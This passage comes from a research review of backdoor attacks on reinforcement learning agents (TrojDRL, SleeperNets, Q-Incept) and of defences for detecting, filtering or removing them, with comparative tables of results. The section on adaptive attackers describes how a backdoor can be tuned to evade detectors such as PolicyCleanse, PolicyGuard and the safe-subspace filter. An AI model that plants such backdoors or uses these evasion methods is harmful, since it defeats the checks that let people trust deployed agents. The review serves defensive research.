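The clean environment probably explains much of the difference from Kiourti and colleagues' result. Vyas and colleagues used it to measure the normal range of activations first, whereas activation clustering has to find the poisoned steps in a mixture without knowing what normal activations look like. Their 92% is somewhat optimistic, because they compared nine versions of the detector at 80 thresholds each, and a real defender would have no triggered episodes to choose the best one with. A cross of lava is also rare, so some of the unusual activity might be a response to an unfamiliar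 layout, which would appear in a clean agent too.

### Retraining after removing suspect data

After removing the suspicious images, a classifier's owner can retrain the network on the rest. Kiourti and colleagues see two obstacles to doing this with an agent. Retraining it by reinforcement learning means returning to the environment, which may produce more triggered states. Supervised training would avoid the environment, but it needs the correct actions, which nobody has.

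A clean environment would remove the first obstacle, but a defender who had one could train a new agent from scratch and would not need to identify the poisoned steps.

Offline reinforcement learning reduces the second obstacle because it can use the remaining records without knowing the correct actions. But the defender would have to remove more than the triggered steps, because SleeperNets also changes the reward for the step before each trigger, by about 4.9 in the earlier warehouse example. If that step stayed in the data and the new agent valued the triggered junction like an ordinary one, the agent would overrate the corridor leading there by about 4.9. Removing a poisoned image from a classifier's training data doesn't leave a similar error in the other images.

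### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse needs the finished network and some clean inputs, but no training data, so it also suits users who outsource training. For each label, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to almost any image. If x is an image, Δ a pattern and m a mask that determines where the pattern covers the image, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

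average error in producing the label on (1 − m)x + mΔ, plus λ × the size of m,

where λ sets how strongly the search favours small patches. For most labels, the patch has to cover much of the image. For the attacker's label, a patch about as small as the real trigger is enough, so an unusually small patch suggests a backdoor.

The method worked on the Breakout agent that Kiourti and colleagues had trained with a targeted backdoor. They write that a defender looking at the reconstructed patch would "arguably claim to have detected the attack trigger." The trigger was a plain square in the corner of the screen, which is about as easy to detect as a trigger can be.

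Neural Cleanse missed the untargeted backdoor because the trigger makes the agent act at random, so no single action has an unusually small patch. Kiourti and colleagues expected this, since the method's developers had not considered untargeted attacks. Kiourti and colleagues also describe "partial" backdoors, whose triggers work only on some inputs. For example, an agent's trigger might work beside a stairwell but not on open floor, and a search for a patch that works everywhere could miss it. Classifiers can have partial backdoors too, and Kiourti and colleagues knew of no defence that had worked against them.

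A trigger search also failed on nearly all of the agents that Gong and colleagues had poisoned through recorded datasets.

False alarms may also be a problem. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which covers a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors, describes "natural" trojans ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor). These are weaknesses that work like backdoors but arise from ordinary training, because the model has learned a misleading shortcut. Agents may be especially likely to cause false alarms in a trigger search, since a few pixels often determine the right action. In Breakout, a clean agent should move when a small patch that looks like the ball appears to one side of the paddle. A search could find that patch and report a backdoor that doesn't exist.

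### No list of actions to test

Neural Cleanse repeats its search for every label and compares the results. This is practical with ten digit labels or four joystick moves, but a robot's motor command can take any value within a range, so there is no finite list of actions to search.

The defender could divide each motor's range into ten settings and run one search for each combination of settings. A four-legged robot in Guo and Huang's tests has eight numbers in each action, so there are 10⁸ combinations. Their humanoid robots have 17 numbers in each action, so there are 10¹⁷. At one second per search, the searches would take about three years for the four-legged robot and about three billion years for a humanoid.

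Comparing labels would also work poorly. If a small patch makes a car steer at 30 degrees, almost the same patch will probably make it steer at 29 or 31, so the attacker's chosen angle won't stand out from nearby angles. The defender could instead search for any patch that causes a large change in steering, but many legitimate objects, including pedestrians, also do that.

Kiourti and colleagues predicted that continuous actions would "require entirely new defense techniques", arguing that all known defences assumed discrete outputs. This is a good argument against trigger searches that go through outputs one at a time, but it doesn't apply to methods that examine the network's weights or activations without listing its outputs.

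### Checking inputs while the agent runs

STRIP tests one input at a time. The defender blends the incoming image with many clean ones and records the network's prediction for each blend. The predictions for an ordinary image should vary, because the blending hides its content. If the image contains a strong trigger, the network should keep predicting the attacker's label.

The usual measure of variety is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each output. An agent that gives four actions equal probability has an entropy of 2 bits. If a trigger raises the target action's probability to 99% and the other three share the rest, the entropy falls to about 0.1 bits, so low entropy is a possible sign of a trigger.

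This defence assumes that blending other inputs into a clean input changes the model's output, while a trigger keeps the output fixed. Agents only partly fit this assumption. If the right action is the same in most states, a clean agent may keep choosing it whatever the defender blends in, and so appear to be responding to a trigger. An untargeted backdoor would keep the entropy of the agent's actions high even when the trigger is present, so the input would look clean. The defender also needs the probability of each action, which some commercial agents may not reveal.

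Guo and Huang nevertheless found that STRIP worked well on agents. They planted targeted TrojDRL backdoors in three Atari games, with a small square of random pixels as the trigger, and compared several detectors with their own, PolicyGuard. They measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen triggered step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

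| Detector | Trained backdoor | Hard-coded backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.900 | 0.482 |
| SCALE-UP (tests whether the answer stays the same when the pixels get brighter) | 0.841 | 0.476 |
| Neural Cleanse | 0.714 | 0.500 |
| PolicyGuard | 0.856 | 0.868 |

Guo and Huang write that classifier defences of this type have "limited efficacy in RL", but STRIP did better on trained backdoors than the method they designed for agents. These scores apply only to visible patches. In the same paper, they tested backdoors that respond to an opponent's movements, and none of the three classifier defences could be used against them.

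The last column shows results for a different kind of attack, in which the attacker supplies two separate policies, one that plays well and one that plays badly, and an "if" statement that switches to the bad one when the trigger appears. Guo and Huang tested a version of Neural Cleanse that doesn't need access to the network's weights, and it still scored exactly 0.5 in every game.

A trigger search can normally improve its patch step by step, because a nearly correct patch makes the target action slightly more likely. A hard-coded check may give no such guidance, since a nearly correct pattern has no more effect than a blank screen. Nine greyscale pixels with 256 possible values each allow about 5 × 10²¹ patterns, far too many to try. Guo and Huang say the defences failed because the backdoor bypasses what the network has learned. That explanation fits trigger searches better than STRIP,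 which doesn't involve a search. STRIP may have failed because blending altered the patch, so it no longer matched the pattern in the "if" statement.

These scores near 0.5 are weak evidence on whether agents are harder to defend than classifiers, because an attacker could put the same "if" statement around an image classifier, and STRIP and Neural Cleanse would presumably fail there too. The attack also works only if the user runs the attacker's software without examining it. Reese and colleagues excluded a related kind of attack, which changes a network's structure, from their programme because a buyer could find it fairly easily by checking the network's definition.

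False alarms are a bigger problem for agents than for classifiers because agents often have to act in real time. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs, an Atari agent that acts 15 times a second will trigger a false alarm about every seven seconds. A user can set aside a suspicious photograph for a person to check, but a self-driving car in traffic still has to act while it waits for that check.

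### Removing inactive neurons

Fine-pruning is based on the assumption that a backdoor uses neurons that are mostly inactive on ordinary inputs. The defender runs clean images through the network, removes the least active neurons, and then briefly retrains it on clean labelled images to repair any damage.

Which of an agent's neurons seem inactive depends on the states the defender runs it through. A walking robot may have neurons that become active only when it is about to fall. A defender who recorded only steady walking could remove them, and the robot would still pass an ordinary test. Removing inactive neurons can also miss a backdoor whose trigger is made from ordinary features. An agent that recognises a cross of lava probably uses neurons that also help it avoid lava in normal play, so they would not be inactive.

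The repair stage is easier to adapt, because an agent can practise in a clean environment instead of learning from labelled images. In tests by Liu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, such practice didn't remove the backdoors without first removing neurons. These tests covered only half of fine-pruning, so they don't show whether the full method would do better.

Reese and colleagues say that removing a backdoor completely without harming a model's normal performance is an unsolved problem for every type of model, including classifiers.

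### Learning from other backdoored agents

A defender with many example networks, some clean and some backdoored, can train a detector to tell them apart. This was the main approach in the TrojAI programme's contests, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA funded and NIST helped run. Teams received example models, built detectors and submitted them for testing on hidden models. The task was to judge whether a whole model had a backdoor. This is easier in one respect than judging a single step, because the detector can run for longer.

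Four rounds used agents. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023) is the public training set for the first, and NIST poisoned a known percentage of its agents. The organisers chose triggers unlike the patches in their image rounds:

| Round | Task | Trigger | Mean AUROC | Detectors included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld, July 2023 | Cross a grid through a gap in the lava | A numerical change to the whole observation | Not in the averages | – |
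| Randomized LavaWorld, August 2023 | Avoid lava in random places | A cross of five lava squares | 0.989 | 19 |
| Colorful Memory, September 2024 | Find an object that matches one seen earlier | A pattern of wall colours | 0.947 | 17 |
| Safety Gymnasium, October 2024 | Drive to a target around an obstacle | Other moving objects that follow or flank the agent | 0.950 | 8 |

In each round, the organisers planted the backdoor mainly by changing the rewards when the trigger was present, so that the agent learned to enter lava, pick the wrong object or drive into the obstacle. Agents in Colorful Memory had to remember the object and the trigger, because neither was visible when they chose. Agents in Safety Gymnasium controlled the speeds of two wheels, so their actions were continuous. The high score there shows that continuous actions don't rule out detection.

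One of the simplest detectors computes statistics of the weights, such as their average and spread, and feeds them to a standard classification program without ever running the agent. According to Reese and colleagues, it reached an AUROC of 0.99 in LavaWorld and 0.95 in Randomized LavaWorld. It scored 0.75 on models that locate objects in images, 0.95 on language models that answer questions, and between 0.72 and 0.99 on malware detectors. Backdoored agents were therefore among the easier models to identify.

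Network size is one likely reason. In a separate test that kept the dataset and type of trigger fixed, Reese and colleagues found that this kind of detection got worse as models grew, probably because a large network can spread a backdoor over many weights. The contest agents had simple tasks and small networks, so a large agent that drives a real car might be much harder to check.

Another detector uses a "trojan signature", a trace that a backdoor leaves in a network's behaviour even when no trigger is present. The defender calculates how much the agent's action scores and value estimates in ordinary states would change if each number in the observation changed slightly. A clean agent near lava should react strongly against moving into it, but an agent that has been rewarded for entering lava may not. A detector trained on these measurements scored 0.99 in LavaWorld and 0.98 in Randomized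 LavaWorld, without adjustment for the new task.

The detector's developers call the signature universal, but both tasks involve similar grids, and both backdoors lead the agent into lava. The result shows that the detector can handle a different trigger, but it is weaker evidence that the detector would catch a backdoor that makes a robot do something harmless in most states.

In a backdoored classifier, the target label's last-layer weights often have an unusually large positive total, because the classifier must assign that label to almost any image that contains the trigger. This older signature carries over less well to reinforcement learning. An agent's most common action may have large weights even without a backdoor, and continuous actions don't each have their own set of weights.

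The contest averages also overstate how well the detectors work. They include only detectors that met a minimum standard, and teams could submit new versions to the same hidden test about twice a day. The analysis used only 48 agents for Colorful Memory and 80 for Safety Gymnasium. Detectors also did worse on more capable agents. In Safety Gymnasium, their accuracy was 94% on agents whose success rate in one test environment was below 98.5%, but only 84% on agents above that threshold.

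The largest obstacle for an ordinary user is getting enough example models. Vyas and colleagues count 300 models for training and testing in the lava contest and argue that few end users could afford to train so many. The organisers knew that real defenders would have fewer, and teams in that round began with a single example model (Majurski, 2023, *rl-randomized-lavaworld-aug2023 is now Live on the Leaderboard*). Someone who downloads one agent for an unusual task may have no examples.

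### The assumptions applied to agents

The table covers the conditions that hold for most image classifiers, the assumptions behind the five defences, and what researchers learned about backdoors by attacking classifiers.

| Assumption from classifier research | For agents | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A small share of poisoned data is enough | Holds | TrojDRL altered 0.025% of training steps |
| Ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor | Holds | Clean and backdoored agents both succeeded about 95% of the time in Vyas and colleagues' tests |
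| The training data are fixed | Holds in part | True of recorded datasets, but an agent that acts collects new data and may meet the trigger again |
| Every input has a correct answer | Fails | Kiourti and colleagues had no correct actions for retraining |
| Examples are independent | Fails | SleeperNets also changes the reward for the step before the trigger |
| One input contains the whole trigger | Holds in part | True of patches, but not of Yu and colleagues' pattern of job sizes |
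| Each output has one consequence, so counting wrong outputs measures success | Fails | Two attacks on Q*bert both succeeded every time but cost the agent 76% and 58% of its return |
| A person can recognise poisoned examples | Holds in part | A patch may look odd, but a poor action often doesn't |
| The defender has clean labelled examples | Holds in part | A clean environment supplies ordinary states, but not correct actions |
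| Poisoned examples form their own group | Fails | They stayed inside a clean group even when Kiourti and colleagues poisoned 10% of steps |
| The network has a short list of possible outputs | Holds in part | True of Atari games, but not of robots with continuous actions |
| The trigger always leads to the same output | Holds in part | Neural Cleanse found a targeted backdoor in Breakout but missed an untargeted one |
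| A defender can reconstruct a simple trigger | Holds in part | It worked in Breakout, but in only 2 of Gong and colleagues' 36 agents |
| A trigger still works after blending with clean inputs | Holds in part | STRIP scored 0.900 on trained backdoors and 0.482 on hard-coded ones in Guo and Huang's tests |
| Backdoors leave traces in the weights | Holds in part | Detectors did well on small agents in TrojAI, usually with many example models |
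| Further training on clean data removes the backdoor | Holds in part | It reduced SCAB's success rate only from 83% to 70% |

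## Defences designed for sequential agents

Most classifier defences examine single inputs or a finished network. Defences for agents can also use the agent's return, which usually falls when a backdoor is active, and a record of its normal behaviour. Some clean each observation before it reaches the agent, some search for the trigger before deployment, and others monitor the agent while it runs. Nearly all need an environment the defender can trust.

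### Projecting observations onto a safe subspace

*Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presents a defence for users who lack the resources to retrain a suspect agent. The user runs the agent in a clean environment, records its observations and calculates the directions in which they vary most. These directions define the "safe subspace". From then on, a filter removes everything outside that subspace from each observation before the agent receives it.

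Suppose the warehouse robot is in a corridor four metres wide and measures its distance from the left and right walls. The two distances always add up to 4, so clean readings lie on a line. A trigger that adds half a metre to both distances turns (1, 3) into (1.5, 3.5), which is impossible in this corridor. The filter projects that reading onto the line, which restores (1, 3). A trigger that adds half a metre to the left distance and subtracts half a metre from the right turns (1, 3) into (1.5, 2.5). That reading is on the line, so the filter leaves it unchanged.

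An attacker wouldn't choose (1.5, 2.5) as a trigger, because the robot would often meet it by chance. But a camera image has thousands of pixels, and many patterns that fit the usual directions of variation hardly ever occur.

Bharti and colleagues assume that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace. They then prove that the filtered agent's return is within ε of the best possible, even when triggers appear, if the number of clean interactions is of the order

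D / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²),

where D is the number of values in each state. When γ is 0.9, this is 10,000 × D/ε². When γ is 0.99, it is 100 million × D/ε², or 10,000 times as much.

Part of that increase comes from holding ε fixed. If an agent can earn at most 1 per step, its return can't exceed 10 when γ is 0.9 or 100 when γ is 0.99. A user who wants to stay within the same percentage of the maximum can accept an ε ten times as large, and needs only 100 times as many interactions.

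More data can't remove all of the error. As *ORAN-DEFEND* restates the result, the loss also includes a term proportional to

√(variance outside the safe subspace) / (1 − γ)².

This loss comes from discarding information that the agent could have used. The user can reduce it by keeping more directions, but each extra direction gives the attacker more room for a trigger.

Bharti and colleagues report that the filter worked well in two Atari games, but later tests gave conflicting results. Yu and colleagues, who developed BehaviorGuard, found that in Breakout the filter raised the score with the trigger from 33 to 221 but cut the score without the trigger from 445 to 212. In *Plan2Cleanse*, Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) found that the filter was the most effective of four defences in both Pong and Breakout, and reduced the Breakout score without the trigger only from 22.9 to 21.5. The two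 teams' Breakout scores are on very different scales, so their agents or rules probably differed too much for a direct comparison.

### Triggers inside the safe subspace

Vyas and colleagues tested the filter on a trigger made from ordinary features of the game Breakout, in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall. The trigger was a single missing brick in a place where normal play would not remove one. The filter removed a white square in the corner of the screen, the kind of trigger that Bharti and colleagues had used, but it didn't remove the missing brick, and the agent played no better with the filter than without it. Keeping more or fewer directions made little difference. The procedure also took several days, longer than training the agent.

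*ORAN-DEFEND* (July 2026) applies the same filter to agents that control mobile networks. Each observation contains eight measurements, such as data rate and signal strength, at 20 successive moments, for a total of 160 numbers. When the researchers moved the triggers of their four adapted attacks entirely outside the safe subspace, the filter restored all the lost return.

They also tested triggers that changed the measurements freely. The table shows the length of each trigger's component outside the safe subspace as a share of the trigger's total length.

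| Adapted attack | Part of trigger outside safe subspace | Lost return recovered |
|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0% |

The defence can also raise an alarm when an observation has an unusually large component outside the subspace. This alarm was nearly perfect for triggers that lay entirely outside the subspace, with an AUROC of at least 0.98, but close to chance for TrojDRL and Q-Incept in the freer test. A nonlinear filter did much better. It was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an observation and then rebuilds it, trained only on clean data, and it recovered between 94% and 100% of the lost return for all four attacks.

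The task probably makes recovery look easier than it would be on most tasks. The agent has only two actions, one that maintains the network's service and one that degrades it, so a healthy agent should always choose the first. A filter could destroy most of the useful information in an observation and still get a perfect score, as long as the result didn't look like the trigger. This may be why the filter worked with as few as eight clean samples, whereas the theoretical formula gives about 16 billion for this agent if ε is 1 and we ignore constant factors. The data were also recordings, so the agent's choices didn't affect a live network.

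### Predicting the next observation

*Recover Triggered States* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2023) uses the environment dynamics to clean the agent's observations. The defence trains a second network on 50,000 steps from a clean environment to predict each state from the previous state and action. If the agent's next observation differs too much from the prediction, the agent receives the prediction instead.

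Even a small prediction error can make an agent choose a very different action. The researchers therefore trained the predictor both to match the next state and to make the agent act as it would have in the real state. For one agent, this raised the average error in the predicted states from 0.41 to 0.63 but lowered the average error in the agent's actions from 0.70 to 0.39.

The second goal mattered most when triggers came close together. The agent that controlled Hopper, the one-legged robot, earned a return of 2,994 without an attack. A trigger on two consecutive steps out of every 20 reduced its return to 64. The ordinary predictor raised it to 679, and the predictor with both goals raised it to 3,085.

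The only test task was Hopper, and the longest attack lasted two consecutive steps. In a longer attack, the predictor would have to base each prediction on the previous one, so its errors would grow. The method is also better suited to triggers inserted into sensor data than to physical triggers. If someone leaves an object on the warehouse floor as a trigger, the robot's observation is accurate, and replacing it with a prediction would hide a real obstacle.

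### Searching for moves that make the agent fail

A defender can also try to find the trigger before deployment instead of filtering it out. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this for two-player games, where the trigger is a sequence of moves by the opponent. The defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like and assumes only that it makes the agent lose.

The defender trains a new opponent by reinforcement learning and rewards it for lowering the suspect agent's reward. The opponent acts for 10 to 40 steps, depending on the game, and then stands still for another 50 while the defender adds up the suspect agent's rewards. The wait is necessary because a triggered agent may take dozens of steps to fail. If a humanoid robot falls over while its opponent is standing still, the opponent's earlier moves were probably a trigger. For four-legged robots, the defender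 looks for an unusually low total reward instead.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents for each type of agent and game, and classified all of them correctly. Their search for a trigger didn't succeed from every starting position. The lowest success rate for a single starting position was 11.6% for four-legged robots and 36.6% for humanoids. If attempts are independent, a defender would need 25 attempts at the lower rate, or seven at the higher one, for a 95% chance of finding a trigger. A search of 2,500 training rounds took about six hours.

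To remove the backdoor, the defender takes episodes in which the agent failed and tries alternative actions in the environment to find better ones. This search supplies the correct actions that behaviour cloning needs. The defender then trains the agent to copy them, along with episodes of normal play. Agents repaired this way won at least 3% more often than agents that had only practised on ordinary games. The repair took about two hours and required access to the agent's weights.

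Guo and colleagues found that the sequence their search produced often looked different from the attacker's trigger but caused a similar loss. Finding such a sequence is enough to identify a backdoored agent, but repairing the agent's response to one sequence may not change its response to another.

### Reconstructing the trigger and retraining

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs the trigger by optimisation in a clean environment, without information about how the attack works, and then modifies the agent to remove the backdoor. According to Guo and Huang, the method needs the agent's value network, which estimates how much return each state will bring. A supplier may leave this network out of a finished agent, because the agent doesn't need it to act.

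*SHINE* (Yuan et al., 2024) identifies the trigger using a method for explaining an agent's decisions, then retrains the agent to ignore it. Yuan and colleagues prove that retraining improves the agent's performance in a poisoned environment and limits how much its performance in a clean one can change. SHINE needs whole episodes in which the trigger appears, so if the trigger makes a robot fall down the stairs, the method can only help prevent later falls.

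Yu and colleagues compared their BehaviorGuard with both methods and with Bharti and colleagues' filter. The table shows average scores in Atari games and win rates in two-player games. The last four columns show results with the trigger present.

| Task | No trigger, no defence | Trigger, no defence | Safe subspace | BIRD | SHINE | BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 221 | 404 | 571 | 518 |
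| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 429 | 653 | 952 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 825 | 1,631 | – | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | – | – | 17.9 | 18.2 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 48.7% | 18.3% | – | 43.6% | 47.2% | 47.8% |
| Sumo | 33.0% | 15.9% | – | 29.3% | 35.8% | 36.6% |
| Run to Goal, four legs | 49.9% | 18.8% | – | 42.4% | 45.2% | 49.7% |

After SHINE's repair, Atari agents scored higher with the trigger than they had without it before the repair. Retraining gives an agent extra practice, so the gain may have little to do with removing the backdoor. STRIP, the classifier defence that blends images, scored 445 in Breakout and 796 in Space Invaders, beating BIRD in both games without retraining the agent.

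The evidence for SHINE is mixed. Chen, Chin and colleagues used its published code and exchanged several emails with its first author, but they couldn't match the reported Atari results and left SHINE out of their comparison. They tested BIRD, which raised the agent's Pong score with the trigger present from 0.03 to 0.96, on a scale where the unrepaired agent scored 1 without the trigger.

### Watching the agent's activations

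Vyas and colleagues used a lava maze to test a detector that looks for neurons with activations outside their normal range. The detector requires the agent's weights and a clean environment, but it doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger or retrain the agent.

However, the detector judged whole episodes, so its warning may come too late. Vyas and colleagues recorded 3,219 observations with the trigger in view over 1,000 episodes, or about three per episode. A useful warning would therefore have to come within about three steps, before the agent walked into the lava. They suggest that the agent could hand control to a person after such a warning.

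Rare triggers also make the detector's 3% false alarm rate harder to accept. If one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, the detector would produce about 30 false alarms for every real one.

### BehaviorGuard

BehaviorGuard looks only at the probabilities that the agent gives to its actions. The defender first records the average probability of each action, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, in clean runs. The drift score at each step is then

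½ × the sum over all actions of ((p − μ) / σ)²,

where p is the current probability of an action.

Suppose the warehouse robot can turn only left or right, and its probability of turning left averages 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If that probability rises to 0.3, the drift score is 1. If a trigger raises it to 0.99, the score is about 62.

BehaviorGuard marks a step as suspicious if its score exceeds 95% of the scores from clean runs. About 5% of ordinary steps are marked too, so the defence acts only after five suspicious steps in a row. If steps were independent, this would happen by chance about three times in 10 million. Neighbouring steps usually resemble each other, so the real rate is probably higher.

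Once it intervenes, BehaviorGuard replaces the agent's choice half the time with the action that was most common at the same step in clean runs, without checking whether the agent is in a similar state. If the robot usually turns right at step 40, the defence may make it turn right at step 40 wherever it is. The full recovery in the table is surprising for such a crude correction, and may depend on the games unfolding in much the same way each time.

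The score also doesn't depend on the state. An emergency stop could look suspicious because it is rare, while a backdoor that makes a car accelerate might not, if the car accelerates most of the time. Waiting for five suspicious steps also leaves the agent exposed to attacks like BadRL, which aim for a few especially harmful actions, because a single action can be enough to make a robot fall down a stairwell.

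Preparing BehaviorGuard and playing 1,000 episodes with it took 35 minutes, compared with 1.3 hours for BIRD, 2.2 hours for Bharti and colleagues' filter and 6.8 hours for SHINE. During those episodes, BehaviorGuard added about 18% to the agent's normal running time, whereas the filter made the agent more than five times slower.

### PolicyGuard

PolicyGuard, by Guo and Huang, evaluates each step as it happens and doesn't need the agent's weights or action probabilities. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. The uncertainty is low near the model's training examples and rises further away from them.

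In the simplest case, the model has seen one example, with no measurement error. With one common choice of model, its uncertainty at a distance d from that example is

1 − exp(−d² / ℓ²),

where ℓ sets how quickly examples become unfamiliar. The uncertainty is 0 at the example itself, 0.63 at a distance of ℓ and 0.98 at twice that distance.

Guo and Huang train the model on 20,000 episodes from a clean environment. A network with memory first turns each sequence of states and actions into a list of numbers, so that the model can take the agent's recent history into account. PolicyGuard needs complete episodes, but the current episode is unfinished while the agent is running. It therefore attaches the endings of earlier episodes to the current one, calculates the uncertainty for each combination and averages the middle half of the results. If this average is high, the step may be a response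 to a trigger.

PolicyGuard did about as well against triggers formed by an opponent's moves as against visible patches. Its AUROC was 0.856 against patches and averaged 0.859 in four two-player games. In those games, SHINE averaged 0.796 and PolicyCleanse 0.718, though SHINE did slightly better than PolicyGuard in one game, a race between four-legged robots.

A detector with an average AUROC of about 0.85 still makes many errors. Against Q-Incept in Pong and Breakout, PolicyGuard caught 75% and 80% of triggered steps and wrongly flagged about 10% of ordinary ones, or about 1.5 false alarms per second at an Atari agent's usual speed. PolicyGuard can flag an action before the agent carries it out, but it doesn't suggest a safer one. It also worked less well when Guo and Huang added strong random noise to the observations, so a faulty sensor could make it less reliable.

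### Planning a way around the trigger

Plan2Cleanse combines a search before deployment with protection while the agent runs. Like PolicyCleanse, it searches for moves that make the agent lose, but it uses Monte Carlo tree search instead of training an opponent. This planning method tries out sequences of moves in a simulator and spends more of its attempts on the branches with the best results, which here are those that reduce the suspect agent's reward the most. For continuous actions, the search sometimes picks a new move at random and otherwise tries one close to the most damaging move so far.

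Chen, Chin and colleagues measured how often each method found a trigger within 1,000 episodes. They ran the tests in a simulated mobile network and two races between simulated robots, using three groups of backdoored agents that differed in how readily they responded to the trigger.

| Backdoored agent | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
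| Humanoid robot | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network, responds readily | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Network, responds moderately | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Network, rarely responds | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

PolicyCleanse was hardly better than random moves against the four-legged robot, which suggests that this backdoor was easy to set off by accident. Plan2Cleanse found no triggers in clean agents.

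While the agent runs, Plan2Cleanse compares the opponent's moves with the dangerous moves it found earlier. If a move is close to one of these, Plan2Cleanse simulates alternative actions for the agent and picks the one with the highest estimated return. It can do this before the opponent has finished the trigger sequence. When no dangerous move appears, the agent acts as usual and loses no performance.

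With the trigger present, the simulator-based defence raised the humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% after a PolicyCleanse repair. A clean agent won 47.0%, so part of the gain probably came from looking ahead in the simulator rather than from countering the backdoor. PolicyCleanse did better on the four-legged robot, with a win rate of 40.3% compared with 31.3% for the simulator-based defence.

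Each replacement action requires 2,000 simulated steps in the robot races and 50 in the mobile network. Those 50 steps took 26 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for most of the decisions such agents make, although the fastest decisions must be made within 10 milliseconds. A robot would need a much faster simulator to replan in real time.

The protection works only against triggers that the search has found, and Chen, Chin and colleagues acknowledge that the search can miss rare ones. Because it looks for large losses, it could also miss a backdoor that makes the agent do what the attacker wants with little loss to the owner, such as taking a slightly longer route past a particular door.

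### What each defence requires

The table compares what the defender must have and whether the defence can act before the trigger causes harm.

| Defence | Trusted environment | Agent's weights | Whole episodes | Retraining | Acts before harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe subspace | Yes, for a sample of observations | No | No | No | Yes, if the trigger lies outside the subspace |
| Recover Triggered States | Yes | Probably, to train the predictor | No | No | Yes, for short attacks on sensor data |
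| PolicyCleanse | Yes, with control of the opponent | Only for repair | No, but 50 steps after the moves | For repair | Yes, before deployment |
| BIRD | Yes | Yes, and the value network | No | Yes | Yes, before deployment |
| SHINE | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only after the trigger has appeared |
| Activation detector | Yes | Yes | Yes, as tested | No | Uncertain |
| BehaviorGuard | Yes | No, but action probabilities | No | No | Only after five suspicious steps |
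| PolicyGuard | Yes | No | No | No | Yes, but offers no replacement action |
| Plan2Cleanse | Yes, as a simulator | No | No | No | Yes, if it has found the trigger |

Chen, Chin and colleagues list Plan2Cleanse as needing no clean data, but it does need a simulator that correctly reproduces what happens when the agent fails. Such a simulator may be harder to obtain than a small sample of clean observations.

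### Attackers who adapt to the defence

An attacker who knows how a defence recognises triggers can evade it just by choosing a trigger that violates the defence's assumption. The missing brick in Breakout shows this for the safe subspace, as do the network triggers that changed the measurements the agent relies on.

Attackers can also change how they plant the backdoor. Yu and colleagues tested a version of the 2025 inception attack, which keeps its rewards within normal limits. Against this attack, BIRD recovered 64% of the lost performance, compared with 88% for ordinary attacks. SHINE recovered 72%, compared with 107%, and BehaviorGuard recovered 109%, compared with 105%. When the trigger was a pattern spread over four observations, BIRD recovered 74%, SHINE 88% and BehaviorGuard 98%.

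Yu and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the lack of unusual rewards. Another explanation is possible for BIRD, which examines the agent's value network. Inception credits the target action with the results of a good action, so the value network may learn that triggered states are worth about as much as ordinary ones. BIRD would then find little difference between them.

These results support the reply that behaviour-based defences don't depend on the trigger's form. PolicyGuard's results also support it, since its AUROC was almost the same against Q-Incept as against TrojDRL. However, PolicyGuard examines the agent's observations as well as its actions, so some of its success against visible patches may come from detecting the patch.

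An attacker can also adapt the agent's behaviour to evade detection. Guo and colleagues tested PolicyCleanse against an attacker who knows about it and trains the agent to lose more slowly, so that its losses don't stand out during the 50-step wait. The attacker runs PolicyCleanse on each new version and slows the losses further until the search finds nothing. This took 10 to 13 rounds and succeeded in all four games.

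PolicyCleanse didn't detect this attacker, but avoiding detection made the backdoor much less useful. Its effect fell by more than 19.6% in every game, and in three of them the triggered agent failed barely more often than a clean one. The triggered agent also took between 14% and 59% more steps to fail, which would give a human supervisor more time to intervene.

Guo and Huang found a similar trade-off with PolicyGuard in two games. Their attacker made the harmful actions resemble normal ones until the model's uncertainty was no higher for them than for ordinary behaviour. The agent didn't learn the backdoor at the usual poisoning rate of 20%, or at 40%. Above 40%, the backdoor began to work, but the agent won fewer ordinary games and the model's uncertainty rose again.

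They conclude that attackers can't combine effectiveness, good ordinary performance and stealth, but testing one way of adapting in two games isn't enough to show this. An attacker who needs only one wrong action at a dangerous moment wouldn't have to teach the agent a long sequence of disguised actions. Yu and colleagues leave attacks adapted to BehaviorGuard for future work, so its good results so far are against attackers who weren't trying to avoid it.

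### When there is no clean environment

A user who trained an agent in a malicious simulator may have no other environment for recording normal behaviour. If the simulator shows triggers during recording, the defence may treat them as normal. *ORAN-DEFEND* tested this by making triggered observations 10% of the data used to calculate the safe subspace. For BadRL's freer trigger, recovery fell from 99.9% to zero because the trigger's direction had become part of the safe subspace.

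A smaller share of triggered data could also cause problems. PolicyGuard's 20,000 episodes contain up to 4 million steps. If 1% of those steps included the trigger, as in the Daze experiments on simulated robots, the model would learn from up to 40,000 triggered steps and might treat the backdoored behaviour as normal. Nobody has tested PolicyGuard on such data.

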